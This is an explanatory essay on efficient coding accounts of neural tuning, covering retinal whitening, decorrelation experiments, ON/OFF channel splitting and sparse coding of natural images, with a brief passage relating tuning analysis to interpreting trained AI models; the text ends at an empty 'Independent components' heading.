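# Efficient coding explanations of neural tuning, and their lessons for interpreting AI models

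## What is neural tuning, and what would count as explaining it?

Neural tuning is how a nerve cell's activity depends on some feature of the world, such as the angle of an edge, the pitch of a sound or the spot where an animal is standing. One family of explanations, efficient coding, proposes that neurons carry as much relevant information as they can under limits such as noise, energy and number of cells. If so, their tuning should follow from the signals an animal normally receives. Psychologists and physiologists proposed this hypothesis in the 1950s and early 1960s, soon after Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of communication. Researchers have since used it to make predictions about cells in the eye, the visual cortex and the parts of the brain that track position. They still disagree about whether a successful prediction shows what a cell is for.

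Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The same stimulus rarely evokes the same number of spikes twice, so physiologists present it repeatedly and average the counts. A tuning curve plots that average against a stimulus variable. Butts and Goldman, in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (2006), note that tuning curves have provided the first description of nearly every sensory system. A neuron's receptive field is the part and pattern of the input that drives it.

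### Four tuned cells

Retinal ganglion cells are the output cells of the eye, and their fibres form the optic nerve. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, recorded from single ganglion cells in cats while moving a spot of light 0.2 mm wide across the retina. One cell fired when the light came on at the centre of its receptive field. When the spot was half a millimetre away, the same cell fired only after the light went off. Other cells had the reverse arrangement, with an "off" centre and an "on" surround. Many cells fired 20 to 30 times a second in the dark, so light changed their ongoing activity.

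Round spots of light are less effective at exciting cells in the cortex, further along the visual pathway. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes a cell that responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, but not at all to the same slit turned horizontal. The cell also didn't respond to a disc of light covering its whole receptive field. The field had a tall, narrow region where light excited the cell, with inhibitory regions on either side. A vertical slit fell only on the excitatory region, while a horizontal one covered a small part of that region and more of the inhibitory ones.

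Place cells and grid cells are tuned to the animal's own position. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires mostly when a rat is in one particular region of its surroundings, for example part of a square platform, as *Symmetries and asymmetries in the neural encoding of 3D space* illustrates. Grid cells are one stage upstream, in the entorhinal cortex. According to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a place cell has only one or two firing fields in a typical small laboratory enclosure, whereas a grid cell has many, evenly spaced in a hexagonal pattern. *An isomorphic mapping hypothesis of the grid representation* gives the distance between neighboring fields as about 30 cm to about 3 m, depending on where the cell is in the entorhinal cortex.

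The stimulus at the peak of a cell's tuning curve is not necessarily the one its responses identify best, so naming the cell after that peak can mislead readers about what it does. In Butts and Goldman's model neuron, which had a bell-shaped curve and little noise, the responses best identified stimuli 37° to either side of the peak. These stimuli were close to the steepest parts of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in firing and is therefore easier to detect. When Butts and Goldman quadrupled the noise without changing the curve, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, add that a tuning curve is a descriptive tool, and that treating it as a mechanism distracts from everything else that affects the cell, including the activity of the surrounding network.

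### Information and redundancy in two neurons

Efficient coding theories quantify information using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A response that takes different values with probabilities p has entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A neuron that is equally likely to fire or stay silent has an entropy of 1 bit. One that fires a tenth of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its response is easier to predict.

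Take two neurons, A and B, viewing neighbouring patches of a scene. Each fires if its patch is bright, which happens half the time, and neighbouring patches match nine times in ten. Each neuron alone has 1 bit of entropy. The pair has only 1.47 bits, since anyone who has seen A's response can usually guess B's. The shortfall is the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B) = 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits.

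Redundancy is the part of a set of responses that could be predicted from the other responses. Two independent neurons with these firing rates could carry 2 bits, so about 27 per cent of this pair's capacity is redundant. A different code removes this redundancy by having one neuron, X, copy A and another, Y, fire only when the two patches differ.

| Left patch, right patch | Probability | Spikes from A, B | Spikes from X, Y |
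|---|---|---|---|
| dark, dark | 0.45 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| bright, bright | 0.45 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| bright, dark | 0.05 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| dark, bright | 0.05 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

X and Y still distinguish all four cases, so they carry the same 1.47 bits. Neither predicts the other any longer, and the average number of spikes per glance falls from 1 to 0.6. Y has also become a crude edge detector, although detecting edges was not a goal.

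Suppose noise reverses A's response one time in ten. The mutual information between the patch and the response is then the entropy of the response minus the part that noise contributes, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Adding a duplicate of A with independent noise raises the total to 0.74 bits, whereas without noise the duplicate would add nothing. Repetition can therefore recover some of the information lost to noise, so a theory of efficient coding must specify the noise level before it can predict how much redundancy neurons should remove.

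### The proposals of Attneave and Barlow

The psychologist Fred Attneave applied this arithmetic to vision. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), he divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells and had people guess whether each in turn was white, black or brown. Six people made between 13 and 26 errors each. From these errors, Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5 per cent redundant. The errors clustered at contours, especially where a contour changed direction. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the scene in a more compact form than the one in which it reaches the eye.

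Attneave's ink bottle, drawn in three flat colours, is easy to predict, and he offered it only as a demonstration. Photographs are less predictable, but still far from random. Simoncelli and Olshausen's *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (2001) cites a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to guess the missing pixels in images stored at four bits per pixel. Their guesses implied that a pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information.

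Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, moved the idea from perception to nerve cells. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he asked about the purpose of sensory relays, the stations where one set of neurons passes signals to the next. He considered three answers, which he did not think were mutually exclusive. Relays might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special meaning for the animal, such as the small moving objects that a frog snaps at. They might be filters that other parts of the brain adjust. Or they might recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. The third answer became the efficient coding hypothesis.

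To make the idea exact, Barlow assumed noiseless fibres that either carry a spike or do not in each short interval. Three quantities limit what such a pathway can transmit: the number of fibres, the number of intervals per second and the average firing rate. Redundancy is then 1 − H/(CT), where H is the average information in a message, T its average duration and C the capacity of the pathway. If the number of fibres and the number of intervals per second are fixed, a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer spikes. The code that uses the fewest spikes on average sends none for the most common input and the most for the rarest, which is the rule that the X and Y neurons follow. Barlow worked through a similar two-fibre case and noticed that one output signalled a relation between the inputs. An experimenter could not describe that relation from the responses to either input alone.

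Barlow's hypotheses led to three predictions: common stimuli should evoke fewer spikes, the recoding should change when the probabilities of the stimuli change, and outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input. Barlow presented no experimental tests, conceded that the assumptions about nerve fibres were too simple, and called the hypotheses orientating ideas.

### What an efficient coding model has to specify

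Later models differ much in their mathematics, but all have three parts: a measure of coding quality, a set of limits, and an assumed distribution of inputs. In a common version, stimuli arrive with probabilities p(s), and the modeller chooses the encoding p(r | s), the rule that turns a stimulus s into a response r, to maximise the mutual information I(r; s) while keeping the average resources used by r within a limit. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the usual procedure, in which the modeller fixes the distribution of stimuli, the general form of the tuning curves and the noise, adjusts the free parameters to maximise the information, and compares the resulting curves with recorded ones. Such a code represents frequent stimuli more precisely than rare ones.

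Each part can change the answer. Simoncelli and Olshausen show how the limits matter using a single noiseless neuron. If the neuron has a maximum response, the most informative arrangement uses every level from zero to the maximum equally often. If its average response is limited instead, the best distribution is exponential, with many weak responses and few strong ones. If its variance is limited, the best distribution is the bell-shaped Gaussian. The inputs matter too, because a code that is optimal for one set of signals may not be optimal for another. In the two-patch world, the X and Y code saves 40 per cent of the spikes, but it would save none if neighbouring patches matched only half the time. Simoncelli and Olshausen also ask the modeller to state which neurons are supposed to be efficient and over what timescale the environment is thought to have shaped them.

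The quality measure is the easiest part to overlook. Mutual information gives a bit about the texture of a wall the same weight as a bit about an approaching predator. Applying the word "relevant" in the definition of efficient coding requires a judgement about what the animal does with its signals, which information theory does not provide.

### Four kinds of "why"

"Why is this cell tuned this way?" has at least four kinds of answer, and the edge-tuned cell in the cat's cortex can illustrate them all.

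One kind of explanation describes the circuit. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that an orientation-tuned cell receives converging input from several cells in the relay between eye and cortex whose receptive fields lie in a row. Their proposal is a mechanistic model because it describes how a circuit produces the responses, regardless of what the responses are for. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* implements this scheme with artificial neurons.

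Another kind of explanation describes how that circuit came about through evolution, growth and learning. These processes are limited in which codes they can produce. Barlow pointed out that even modest inputs have an impossibly large number of possible codes, and presumed that genes, chance and the difficulty of building certain circuits narrow the range. Two animals in the same environment could then end up with different tuning for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

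The statistics of the input could explain why a neuron is tuned to edges. Natural scenes are full of edges, so a code fitted to those scenes might well contain edge detectors. The best-known explanation of this type is sparse coding, which represents each input with a few active elements from a large learned set.

The remaining kind concerns how the rest of the brain uses the cell's signal. This use can favour tuning that transmission alone would not. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, scored sets of tuning curves by how well an animal could build motor responses from them. The best width, and the best mix of curves that peak and curves that only rise or fall, depended on the responses required. Barlow also saw that an economical code can make a signal harder to use. Control of the pupil seems to need the average light level, which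 a redundancy-reducing code tends to subtract.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a neural state carries from information that is useful for the animal's goals, information in a format that other neurons could read, and information that the system actually uses. An experimenter can establish the first three by recording from cells and still not know the fourth. The most direct evidence of use comes from interfering with the cells. There is fairly good evidence that monkeys use the information in the motion-sensitive area MT, because altering activity there changes their judgements of which way a field of dots is moving. Behaviour alone can sometimes supply evidence too. The paper describes frogs that reportedly hunt cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms, although the cutouts share only a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests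 that prey detection uses only those shared features, provided that the frog's brain handles cardboard in the same way as real prey.

Efficient coding models are normative, meaning that they derive neural responses as the best solution to a stated problem under stated limits. They therefore explain tuning partly by the statistics of the input and partly by an assumption about what the responses are used for. Kriegeskorte and Wei write that when the derived tuning matches the recorded tuning, the function of conveying information "may explain" it. The "may" is needed because a learning process exposed to the same statistics could produce the same tuning even if nothing downstream used it.

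A tuning pattern is a by-product if it appears because of something else, neither selection nor training favoured it for itself, and nothing uses it. It still has a circuit and a developmental history, or reflects the statistics of the input. Evolutionary biologists call such features spandrels. Barlow mentioned a related possibility, that relays are "mere accidents of embryological or evolutionary development" which pass signals on largely unchanged. He set it aside as uninteresting but advised readers to bear it in mind. The label applies to the pattern and not necessarily to the whole cell, so a neuron may be indispensable to an animal even if the pattern an experimenter noticed is a by-product.

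The same question arises for a trained AI model. Researchers can plot the activation of each unit in an artificial neural network against a property of the input, just as physiologists plot firing rates, and many units have clear tuning. The model's developers chose the training objective, assembled the data and can read the strength of every connection, so they know far more about the model than physiologists know about a cat's brain. But the objective usually scores the model's outputs and doesn't specify which internal patterns produce them, so researchers still have to find out how the model uses any given pattern. Baker and colleagues apply their distinction to language models: a state inside the model may correlate with a concept, but to show that the model uses the state to represent that concept, researchers have to alter it and find that the output changes as they predicted.

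## How does efficient coding explain the responses of cells in the eye?

The eye is a good place to test efficient coding because researchers can measure both the light that enters it and the signals that leave it. The first quantitative success was a prediction about a single type of cell in the fly. The only fact about the environment it required was how often each level of contrast occurs.

### One cell with a limited range

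A cell's voltage can vary only between certain limits, and random fluctuations blur nearby values, so other cells can distinguish only a limited number of response levels. If there are four levels, a cell that uses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.02 carries about 1.23 bits per response, while one that uses them equally often carries 2 bits.

The uneven pattern could arise if stimuli ran from 0 to 1, small values were much more common than large ones, and the cell gave each quarter of the scale its own level. To use the levels equally often, the cell should put its three boundaries at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the stimuli it meets. Two of the boundaries then fall inside the old bottom level, and the new top level includes all of the old top two. The cell can no longer tell apart the rare stimuli in those two levels, but it gains 0.77 bits on average.

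The same reasoning gives a whole response curve. Let c be the contrast and o = g(c) the response, which rises from 0 to a maximum o_max. Contrasts in a narrow interval dc produce responses in a narrow interval do, and the two intervals have equal probability:

P(o) do = P(c) dc.

If the noise is small and the same at every level, it subtracts a fixed amount from the information, so the best code is the one with the highest response entropy. Equal use of all responses achieves this, which means P(o) = 1/o_max. Substituting and integrating from the lowest contrast up to c gives

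g(c) = o_max ∫ P(c′) dc′.

The integral is the cumulative distribution of the input, which is the proportion of contrasts at or below c. The curve is therefore steepest around the most common contrasts and almost flat where contrasts are rare. Engineers use the same procedure, called histogram equalisation, to improve washed-out photographs.

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, applied this rule to the blowfly's large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the photoreceptors of the compound eye and respond with graded voltages instead of spikes. Laughlin measured natural contrasts from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. Contrast here means the difference between a point's brightness and the local average, divided by that average. Laughlin then let the cells adapt to a steady light and recorded their responses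 when it suddenly brightened or dimmed. The responses lay close to the cumulative curve, as Atick (1992) shows in the review *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*

Laughlin took the shape of the predicted curve entirely from the scans, so he could not adjust it to fit the cells. However, many cells that saturate have S-shaped response curves, so the match is persuasive because of the curve's steepness and position.

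The prediction also assumes that the fly cell is limited by the range of its responses. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a 1998 experiment by Baddeley and colleagues, who showed natural scenes to cats and monkeys and found that firing rates in the visual cortex followed an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution suits cells with a limit on average firing, but it would be a poor one for Laughlin's cells. Modellers can explain responses much more easily if they choose the limit after seeing the responses than if they must establish it independently.

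### Whitening and the centre-surround field

Histogram equalisation makes a cell use its response levels equally often, but it doesn't stop neighbouring cells from repeating each other's signals. Atick uses written English to show that the second problem is larger. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.76 bits per character. The unequal frequencies of the letters reduce this by about 15 per cent, to 4.03 bits. The dependence of each letter on the others removes about another 55 per cent of the original capacity, leaving about 1.4 bits. Most of the redundancy in natural images likewise comes from the similarity of nearby points.

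From 1990 onwards, Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out how a retina should remove this redundancy. They described images as sums of gratings, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of stripe pairs in each degree of visual angle, so low frequencies correspond to broad patches of light and high frequencies to fine detail. David Field had found in 1987 that the power of natural images falls as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, so their amplitude, the square root of power, falls as 1/f. Most of the signal is in broad patches, which means that neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness.

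Suppose the retina multiplies each frequency by a gain K, and let R = 1/f² be the power of the input. In Atick's derivation, the best gain at each frequency minimises

K²R − ρ log K².

The term K²R is the power of the response, which uses up the cells' limited range. The logarithm increases with the information the retina preserves, and ρ sets the weight of that information relative to power. Setting the derivative with respect to K² to zero gives K² = ρ/R, so K is proportional to f. The response then has power ρ at every frequency. Engineers call a signal with equal power at all frequencies white, and the filtering that produces it whitening. In a white signal, responses at different positions are uncorrelated.

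Atick compared this prediction with published measurements of how sensitive monkeys and people are to gratings in bright light. At low frequencies, sensitivity rose roughly in proportion to f, so multiplying it by the 1/f amplitude of natural images gave a nearly flat line. Above the frequency of peak sensitivity, the line fell. The gain should not keep rising because random variation in the arrival of photons is about equally strong at all spatial frequencies, and a rising gain would amplify this noise most where the signal is weakest. The table illustrates this with an incoming noise amplitude of 0.05.

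| Stripe pairs per degree | Signal entering | Gain | Signal leaving | Noise leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 16 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 32 | 1 | 1.6 |

Above 20 stripe pairs per degree, most of the output is noise. Atick therefore added a filter that suppresses frequencies where noise dominates, then whitened what remained. The combined gain rises with frequency to a peak, then falls.

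This gain curve corresponds to the receptive fields that Kuffler found in cats. Because gain is low at low frequencies, a cell responds weakly to uniform light. It can do this by subtracting the light in a surrounding ring from the light at the centre. Because gain is also low at high frequencies, the cell averages light over a small area, which gives the centre its width. These two properties together produce an excitatory centre with an inhibitory surround, or the reverse.

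The theory also predicts how the field changes in dim light. If the light falls a hundredfold, the signal falls a hundredfold but photon noise only tenfold, so noise becomes ten times larger relative to the signal. In the example, the frequency at which signal and noise are equal drops from 20 stripe pairs per degree to 2. The retina should then average over a wider area and subtract less, so the surround should weaken and eventually disappear. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this change.

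Atick calculated sensitivity curves for different light levels and compared them with measurements from human observers. He used the same constants for every curve, varying only the light level, and the curves matched the data well. But the measurements relied on people's judgements of gratings, which depend on the brain as well as the eye. Atick acknowledged that the peak sensitivity of single ganglion cells shifts less with light level than the theory predicts, and suggested that this was because every cell in the model has the same receptive field.

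Efficient coding can also explain why colour-sensitive cells differ between primates and goldfish. In one macaque species, the red-sensitive and green-sensitive photoreceptors respond most to wavelengths only about 30 nanometres apart, so their signals are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the sum of the two signals has 19 times the power of their difference. The sum is strong enough to whiten, which gives its filter a centre and surround, but the difference is so weak that it must be averaged over space to reduce noise. Adding the two filters gives a cell with, for example, a red-excited centre and a green-inhibited surround, which is the common type in primates. In goldfish the peaks are about 90 nanometres apart, so the difference signal is stronger and its filter can have a surround too. This matches goldfish cells that compare red with green in the centre and make the opposite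 comparison in the surround.

### Testing decorrelation with recordings

These comparisons used sensitivity to gratings, but a direct test requires responses to natural input. Dan, Atick and Reid reported such a test in anaesthetised cats in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They played films, including *Casablanca*, for 20 to 60 minutes while recording from individual cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Natural scenes are correlated over time as well as space, and at low spatial frequencies their power is inversely proportional to the square of temporal frequency. If the cells whiten their input, their firing should have equal power at low and high temporal frequencies.

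The power spectra of 51 cells' responses to the films were nearly flat between 3 and 15 cycles per second, deviating from flatness by an average of 10.8 per cent. The control was white noise, a random flicker with equal power at all frequencies. A cell that whitens films should overemphasise fast changes in white noise, and the spectra of 75 cells did rise with frequency, deviating from flatness by 50.7 per cent. The nearly flat response to films was therefore not a fixed property of the cells' firing.

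Dan and colleagues also predicted responses to short films from receptive fields mapped with white noise. Their model added up the light in the receptive field and set negative results to zero. Across 49 cells, the correlation between predicted and recorded firing averaged 0.48, only slightly below the agreement between repeated recordings of the same film. Filtering that is mostly linear could therefore explain the whitening. However, the experiment looked at single cells over time, so it could not show whether neighbouring cells send different signals, which the surround is supposed to ensure.

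In 2012 two neuroscientists tested that claim in isolated salamander retinas. They recorded from many ganglion cells at once while showing the retinas a flickering pattern with correlations like those of natural scenes, then compared the cells' spike counts in 50-millisecond windows. The spike counts were correlated between cells up to about 400 micrometres apart, while the stimulus was correlated over at least twice that distance, so the retina had decorrelated its input, as the theory predicts.

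The researchers then worked out which parts of the retina's processing reduced the correlation between cells. Their baseline was the correlation expected if each cell's receptive field had only a centre. For cells 300 micrometres apart, the retina removed 92 per cent of this correlation. The receptive field's surround accounted for about 25 per cent of the reduction, random variation in spiking for about 15 per cent, and nonlinear responses for about 60 per cent.

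The main nonlinearity was a high threshold, which kept the cells silent most of the time and made them fire in short bursts. A high threshold weakens the correlation between cells, because signals that rise and fall together reach their highest peaks together less often. Suppose two signals with bell-shaped distributions have a correlation of 0.6, and each cell fires only during the top 5.5 per cent of its own signal. The correlation between the cells' firing is then about 0.28. If the signals' correlation is −0.6, the correlation in firing is only about −0.06, because signals that move in opposite directions almost never peak together.

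A high threshold also suits a cell that has to signal with few spikes, because low spike counts are especially unreliable. The researchers calculated that a typical salamander cell, which averaged 1.1 spikes per second, would transmit the most information by staying silent 94.5 per cent of the time and firing at 20 spikes per second for the rest. The recorded cells responded less abruptly, but the median cell still carried 73 per cent of the information possible at its average rate. The estimate for macaque cells, from published recordings, was 81 per cent. Laughlin's smooth curve is efficient for a graded voltage with constant noise, while this more abrupt response is efficient for a cell limited to a few unreliable spikes.

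The salamander experiment supports the textbook claims that natural images are redundant and that the optic nerve carries a decorrelated signal. The textbook account says the surround decorrelates the signal by subtracting what neighbouring points have in common, but in the experiment the surround played only a minor role. The experiment also weakens the link between decorrelation and efficiency. In the researchers' model, raising the threshold made cells less correlated but more redundant, because correlation captures only part of the dependence between signals that are mostly zero. Noise also lowers correlation, but it destroys information. Low correlation between cells is therefore weak evidence of an efficient code unless someone also measures the information.

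It is uncertain how much of the decorrelation comes from the surround. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, warn that models fitted to white noise, the method used for the salamander cells, may underestimate the surround. In their recordings from mice and marmosets (small monkeys), such models overestimated the correlations between cells, and models with a surround fitted to gratings came closer to the measured values. The salamander researchers had checked for this problem by estimating the surrounds again with the natural-like flicker, and found no extra decorrelation.

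Karamanlis and colleagues also raised a more serious difficulty by making the stimulus more natural. Eyes jump from one point in a scene to another, so the researchers moved photographs across isolated marmoset retinas along gaze paths recorded from living marmosets. They compared the four most numerous types of ganglion cell, which are the ON and OFF versions of midget cells, which have small receptive fields, and of the larger parasol cells. ON cells respond more strongly to brightening, and OFF cells to darkening. OFF midget cells strongly decorrelated the input, but the responses of ON parasol cells were nearly as correlated as the images themselves. For nearby parasol cells, more than 20 per cent of the information in single cells could be redundant.

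Protection against noise is a poor explanation for this redundancy, because the ON parasol cells were also the most reliable of the four types. The redundancy appears to come from another nonlinearity. A parasol cell combines signals from many small subunits within its receptive field, and each subunit passes on mainly increases or mainly decreases in light. Fine texture can therefore excite the cell even when its light and dark parts average out. When the eye lands on a textured patch, many parasol cells fire together, including ON and OFF cells, which normally respond to opposite changes. A nonlinearity before the signals are combined can therefore raise correlations between cells, even though a threshold afterwards lowers them.

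Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the shared firing helps the brain detect features such as local contrast. They do not rule out that parasol and midget cells form an efficient code together, although the two types send signals along different pathways. On present evidence, efficient coding describes OFF midget cells better than ON parasol cells. A theory of the whole retina also needs to account for the functions of its different cell types.

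Efficient coding predicts centre-surround fields even without the assumption that cells are linear. In numerical models that optimise filters and nonlinearities together, with substantial noise in the input and output, the best filters still have a centre and a surround. The best nonlinearities cut off negative signals, so the cells divide into ON and OFF types.

### When to split a signal between ON and OFF cells

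Because firing rates cannot be negative, a single cell that signals both brightening and darkening needs a fairly high firing rate in average light, so that the rate can rise or fall. With a pair of cells, one can fire for increases in light and the other for decreases, and both can be nearly silent in average light. This uses fewer spikes but requires an additional channel, and the brain does not split every variable in this way.

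*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) derives a rule for when splitting is optimal. In its model, a set of non-negative responses encodes a variable I, and a downstream readout must recover I exactly as a weighted sum of the responses plus a constant. The best code minimises the average squared response plus λ times the squared readout weights. These two terms represent the energy used by firing and by synapses, and λ sets their relative importance.

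In a split code, one cell responds in proportion to I − b when I is above some point b, and the other in proportion to b − I when it is below. Let A be the average of (I − b)² over all stimuli, counting values of I below b as zero, and let B be the matching average for the OFF cell. Once the strengths of the two responses have been optimised, the total cost is

2√λ (√A + √B).

For a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best split is at zero, where √A + √B is 0.82. A single cell has to cover the whole range from its lowest point, which gives 1.15. Splitting the range between two cells therefore reduces this value by about 29 per cent.

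Now suppose that I is never negative and is often exactly zero. Setting b at zero gives a single ON channel. Raising b by a small amount ε saves the ON cell some firing and lowers √A by ε⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩, where the angle brackets denote averages. But the OFF cell now has to fire whenever I is zero, which raises √B by ε√P(I = 0). The single channel is cheaper when

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩.

If I is zero with probability q and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is q = 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The best code has both ON and OFF cells when q is below this threshold. As q rises, the range covered by the OFF cell shrinks, until the cell disappears at the threshold. Dorrell and colleagues found the same transition when they optimised the responses numerically.

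The rule depends on the sparsity of the variable, or how often it is zero, not on how rarely the cells fire. A salamander ganglion cell is silent most of the time even though the contrast it encodes is constantly changing. The model leaves out noise and treats one variable at a time, so it cannot predict the numbers of ON and OFF cells or the shapes of their receptive fields. Real cells are also not always silent on their non-preferred side, since many of those Kuffler recorded kept firing in the dark. The rule does account for a broad difference between the eye and the cortex. Local contrast varies in both directions almost everywhere in a scene, which favours splitting it between ON and OFF cells. An edge at a particular place and angle is usually absent, so a single channel that stays quiet until the edge appears is more efficient.

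## Why do natural images yield edge detectors, and what does the match prove?

Hubel and Wiesel's edge-tuned cells are harder to explain by efficient coding than retinal cells. Many of them, called simple cells, have receptive fields that are localised, oriented and bandpass, meaning that each field covers a small part of the scene, responds best to one angle, and responds to a limited range of spatial frequencies, typically one or two octaves wide (an octave is a doubling). Whitening does not predict these properties. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained all three from photographs by adding one requirement, that each image activate only a few elements of the code. Their result is probably the best-known success of efficient coding in the cortex, but it is unclear how much it proves.

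### What whitening leaves out

Whitening depends only on how pairs of points vary together. These pairwise correlations determine an image's power at each spatial frequency, but not each grating's phase, the position of its stripes. An edge consists of gratings of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Shifting the gratings at random turns the edge into cloudy noise but leaves the power and the pairwise correlations unchanged.

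Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed a similar loss with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then generated a new image with the same pair statistics. The new image had no lines. When they matched the statistics of 3 × 3 pixel blocks instead, the generated image contained lines.

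Principal component analysis is a standard way of removing pairwise correlations. It finds the pattern along which images vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Olshausen and Field applied this method to patches of natural scenes in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. The patterns spread across the whole patch, and most resembled no known cortical cell. Noise with the same power spectrum as natural images but random phases gave patterns that looked identical, so the edges in the photographs had made no difference.

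Whitening also leaves the choice of filters open. Let z be a list of whitened responses. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, which means that every response has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. A rotation R gives new responses Rz, each a mixture of the old ones, and their covariance is

⟨(Rz)(Rz)ᵀ⟩ = R⟨zzᵀ⟩Rᵀ = RRᵀ.

If whitened responses are rotated by a matrix R, their covariance becomes RRᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so they are still white. For a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a rotation has 32,640 free angles, and whitening does not fix any of them. Centre-surround filters and principal components rescaled to equal variance both whiten the responses.

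A small example shows how one rotation could be better than another. Suppose two independent causes, s₁ and s₂, each equal 0 with probability 0.8, +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.1. A "separate" code has one unit for each cause. A "mixed" code, rotated by 45°, has units for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. In both codes the responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but the separate code has 0.4 active units on average, while the mixed code has 0.68. The mixed units are also statistically dependent, since one is silent whenever the other responds at full strength.

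If the causes had Gaussian distributions, the two codes would be equally good, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. But natural images are not Gaussian. As Simoncelli and Olshausen point out, a whitened photograph still contains visible lines and contours. Oriented filters applied to natural images also have responses near zero most of the time, but very strong responses are more common than they would be in a Gaussian distribution. Field argued in 1987 that this sparseness was an important property of a neural code.

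### Sparse coding, step by step

Olshausen and Field described an image patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of each pixel. The patterns φᵢ, or basis functions, form a dictionary that is the same for every image. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the current image and corresponds to the activity of one neuron. The best code minimises

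E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared error between the image and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second penalizes activity, with λ setting the penalty's weight and σ its scale. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for the function S, with similar results. For the same total squared activity, all three give a smaller penalty when a few coefficients carry most of the activity. With |x|, for example, coefficients of 1 and 0 give a total penalty of 1, while two coefficients of about 0.71 give 1.41.

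The algorithm alternates between inferring the coefficients and updating the dictionary. During inference the dictionary stays fixed, and the coefficients for one patch change until E stops falling:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ).

The term bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the image, like the response of a linear receptive field. Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between patterns i and j, so active units suppress others with similar patterns. The last term pulls each coefficient towards zero.

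For example, suppose patterns P and Q each have length 1 and overlap by 0.8, and the image is an exact copy of P. Matching alone would give P a response of 1 and Q a response of 0.8. If S is |x|, σ is 1 and λ is 0.1, inference instead gives P a response of 0.9 and Q a response of zero. Q doesn't respond because P already accounts for most of what Q would match.

To update the dictionary, the algorithm changes each pattern to reduce the remaining error:

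Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩,

where Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate and the average covers a batch of patches. Only patches that activate a pattern can change it, so different patterns specialise in different structures. Olshausen and Field also kept adjusting the length of each pattern to give all the coefficients equal variance. Otherwise the patterns could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the cost without making the code any sparser.

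The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first whitened them and removed the finest detail. Without whitening, the squared error would have depended mainly on broad areas of light. They then took patches of 16 × 16 pixels, started 192 patterns at random values and updated them after every 100 patches. The patterns stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

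The vast majority of the learned patterns were localised, oriented and bandpass. Together they covered the image patch at many angles and several scales. When Olshausen and Field mapped the units' receptive fields with single spots, much as a physiologist maps a cell's, the fields looked very similar to the patterns. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Training lowered the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10 per cent of the image variance.

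The edge detectors depended on structure in the photographs. When Olshausen and Field ran the same algorithm on artificial images made by adding up a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they made the images from a few gratings, it learned gratings.

### Independent components

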